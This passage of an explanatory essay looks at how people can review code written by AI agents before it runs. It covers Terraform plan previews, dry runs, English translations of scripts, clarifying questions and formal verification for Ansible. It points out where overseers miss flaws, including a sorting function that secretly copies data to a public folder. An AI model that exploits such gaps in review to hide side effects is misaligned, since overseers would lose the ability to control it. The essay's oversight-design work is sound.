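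The list can reveal consequences that are hard to see in the code. In HashiCorp's tutorial *Create a Terraform plan*, an engineer changes the value of a secret key. The preview shows that Terraform can't update the affected resource in place, so it will destroy it and create a new one. The last line reads "Plan: 1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy." An overseer who knows nothing about Terraform could at least ask what will be destroyed.

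The preview marks most of what it leaves out. Values that won't exist until the change happens appear as "(known after apply)", and secrets appear as "(sensitive value)". A note such as "(2 unchanged attributes hidden)" shows how many details are missing. A model-written summary usually has no such markers, so its reader can't tell whether it describes a short script in full or a long one with most of the details left out.

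Terraform can't preview everything, though. Engineers can attach scripts, called provisioners, that run when Terraform creates or destroys a resource. HashiCorp's *Use provisioners to perform post-apply operations* warns that Terraform can't reliably predict what these scripts will do. *Provisioners*, in the documentation for OpenTofu, an open-source version of Terraform, explains that they "can in principle take any action". The same is true of an agent's Python script. Terraform's previews work because its language describes a limited set of changes, and a general-purpose script would need a dry run instead.

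A preview, like the list from a dry run, can go out of date, so HashiCorp lets engineers save a plan and later apply exactly the changes it lists. An agent could similarly save the list of files from a dry run, then run a second program that deletes only those files. The approved list would stay fixed, but the second program would have to check the register again for new legal holds.

### Does the length problem just move into English?

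The English translation of the file-deletion script takes eleven lines to cover twelve lines of Python, so a complete description of a long script would also be long. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that plans in their notation can be even longer than code, with a 10-line Python script becoming a 30-line plan.

Targeted questions reduce the reading but don't eliminate it. With GPT-5.4, the system built by Yuan and colleagues asked about 9 questions per task on the general programming tasks and 86 on the finance tasks, roughly one for every four lines of code. At 30 seconds each, 86 questions would take 43 minutes to answer. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, the system asked only about 3 and 12. Asking fewer questions would probably leave more mistakes in the code, because more than half of each model's questions led to a change.

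Every way of shortening a description has a drawback. If the software hides most of the text and opens only the suspicious parts, the reader depends on whatever selected those parts. If it replaces an algorithm with the properties the result must have, the reader learns nothing about other effects. For example, a sorting function that also copied the list to a public folder would still return the right items in the right order.

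Shorter prose can lose important details too. Tang and colleagues tested their system on standard editing tasks in which a model first changed a summary and then changed the code to match. The results were 1.9% worse on average than when the model edited the code directly. Most errors arose because the summary had left out or simplified something essential, such as a boundary condition. But expert raters found important changes harder to spot in the most detailed descriptions. An overseer may therefore miss a flaw if the description leaves it out or surrounds it with too much other detail.

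Shortening by a fixed rule is safer in one respect, because the reader knows what kind of thing has been left out. For example, a tool could show every action that deletes, sends or pays for something, along with every condition that affects it, and report how many lines it has hidden. This would greatly shorten a 300-line script that mostly formats a report and deletes files in only one place, but it would barely shorten the file-deletion script, where nearly every line affects what gets deleted.

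Another option is to start with a short description and check the code against it. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu and colleagues, 2025) does this for Ansible, a language for configuring computers remotely. The user approves a brief statement in a formal language that resembles English, and a verifier checks whether the generated code satisfies it. For example, "Copy a file from one folder to another" could mean copying it within the remote computer or sending it there from the controlling computer, and the formal statement has to specify which. The researchers intended the first meaning, but six models they tried all chose the second.

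On 21 tasks, the verifier confirmed 83% of the correct programs and caught 92% of the incorrect ones. The statements are short partly because they leave some choices open, such as who will own a new file. In the full design, the user would review these choices as well, but the evaluation did not include that step. The verifier relies on a database of facts about the systems that Ansible manages, such as the correct names of software packages. A company whose agents often delete, move or share files could build something similar for those tasks, but it would be a lot of work for a script that runs once.
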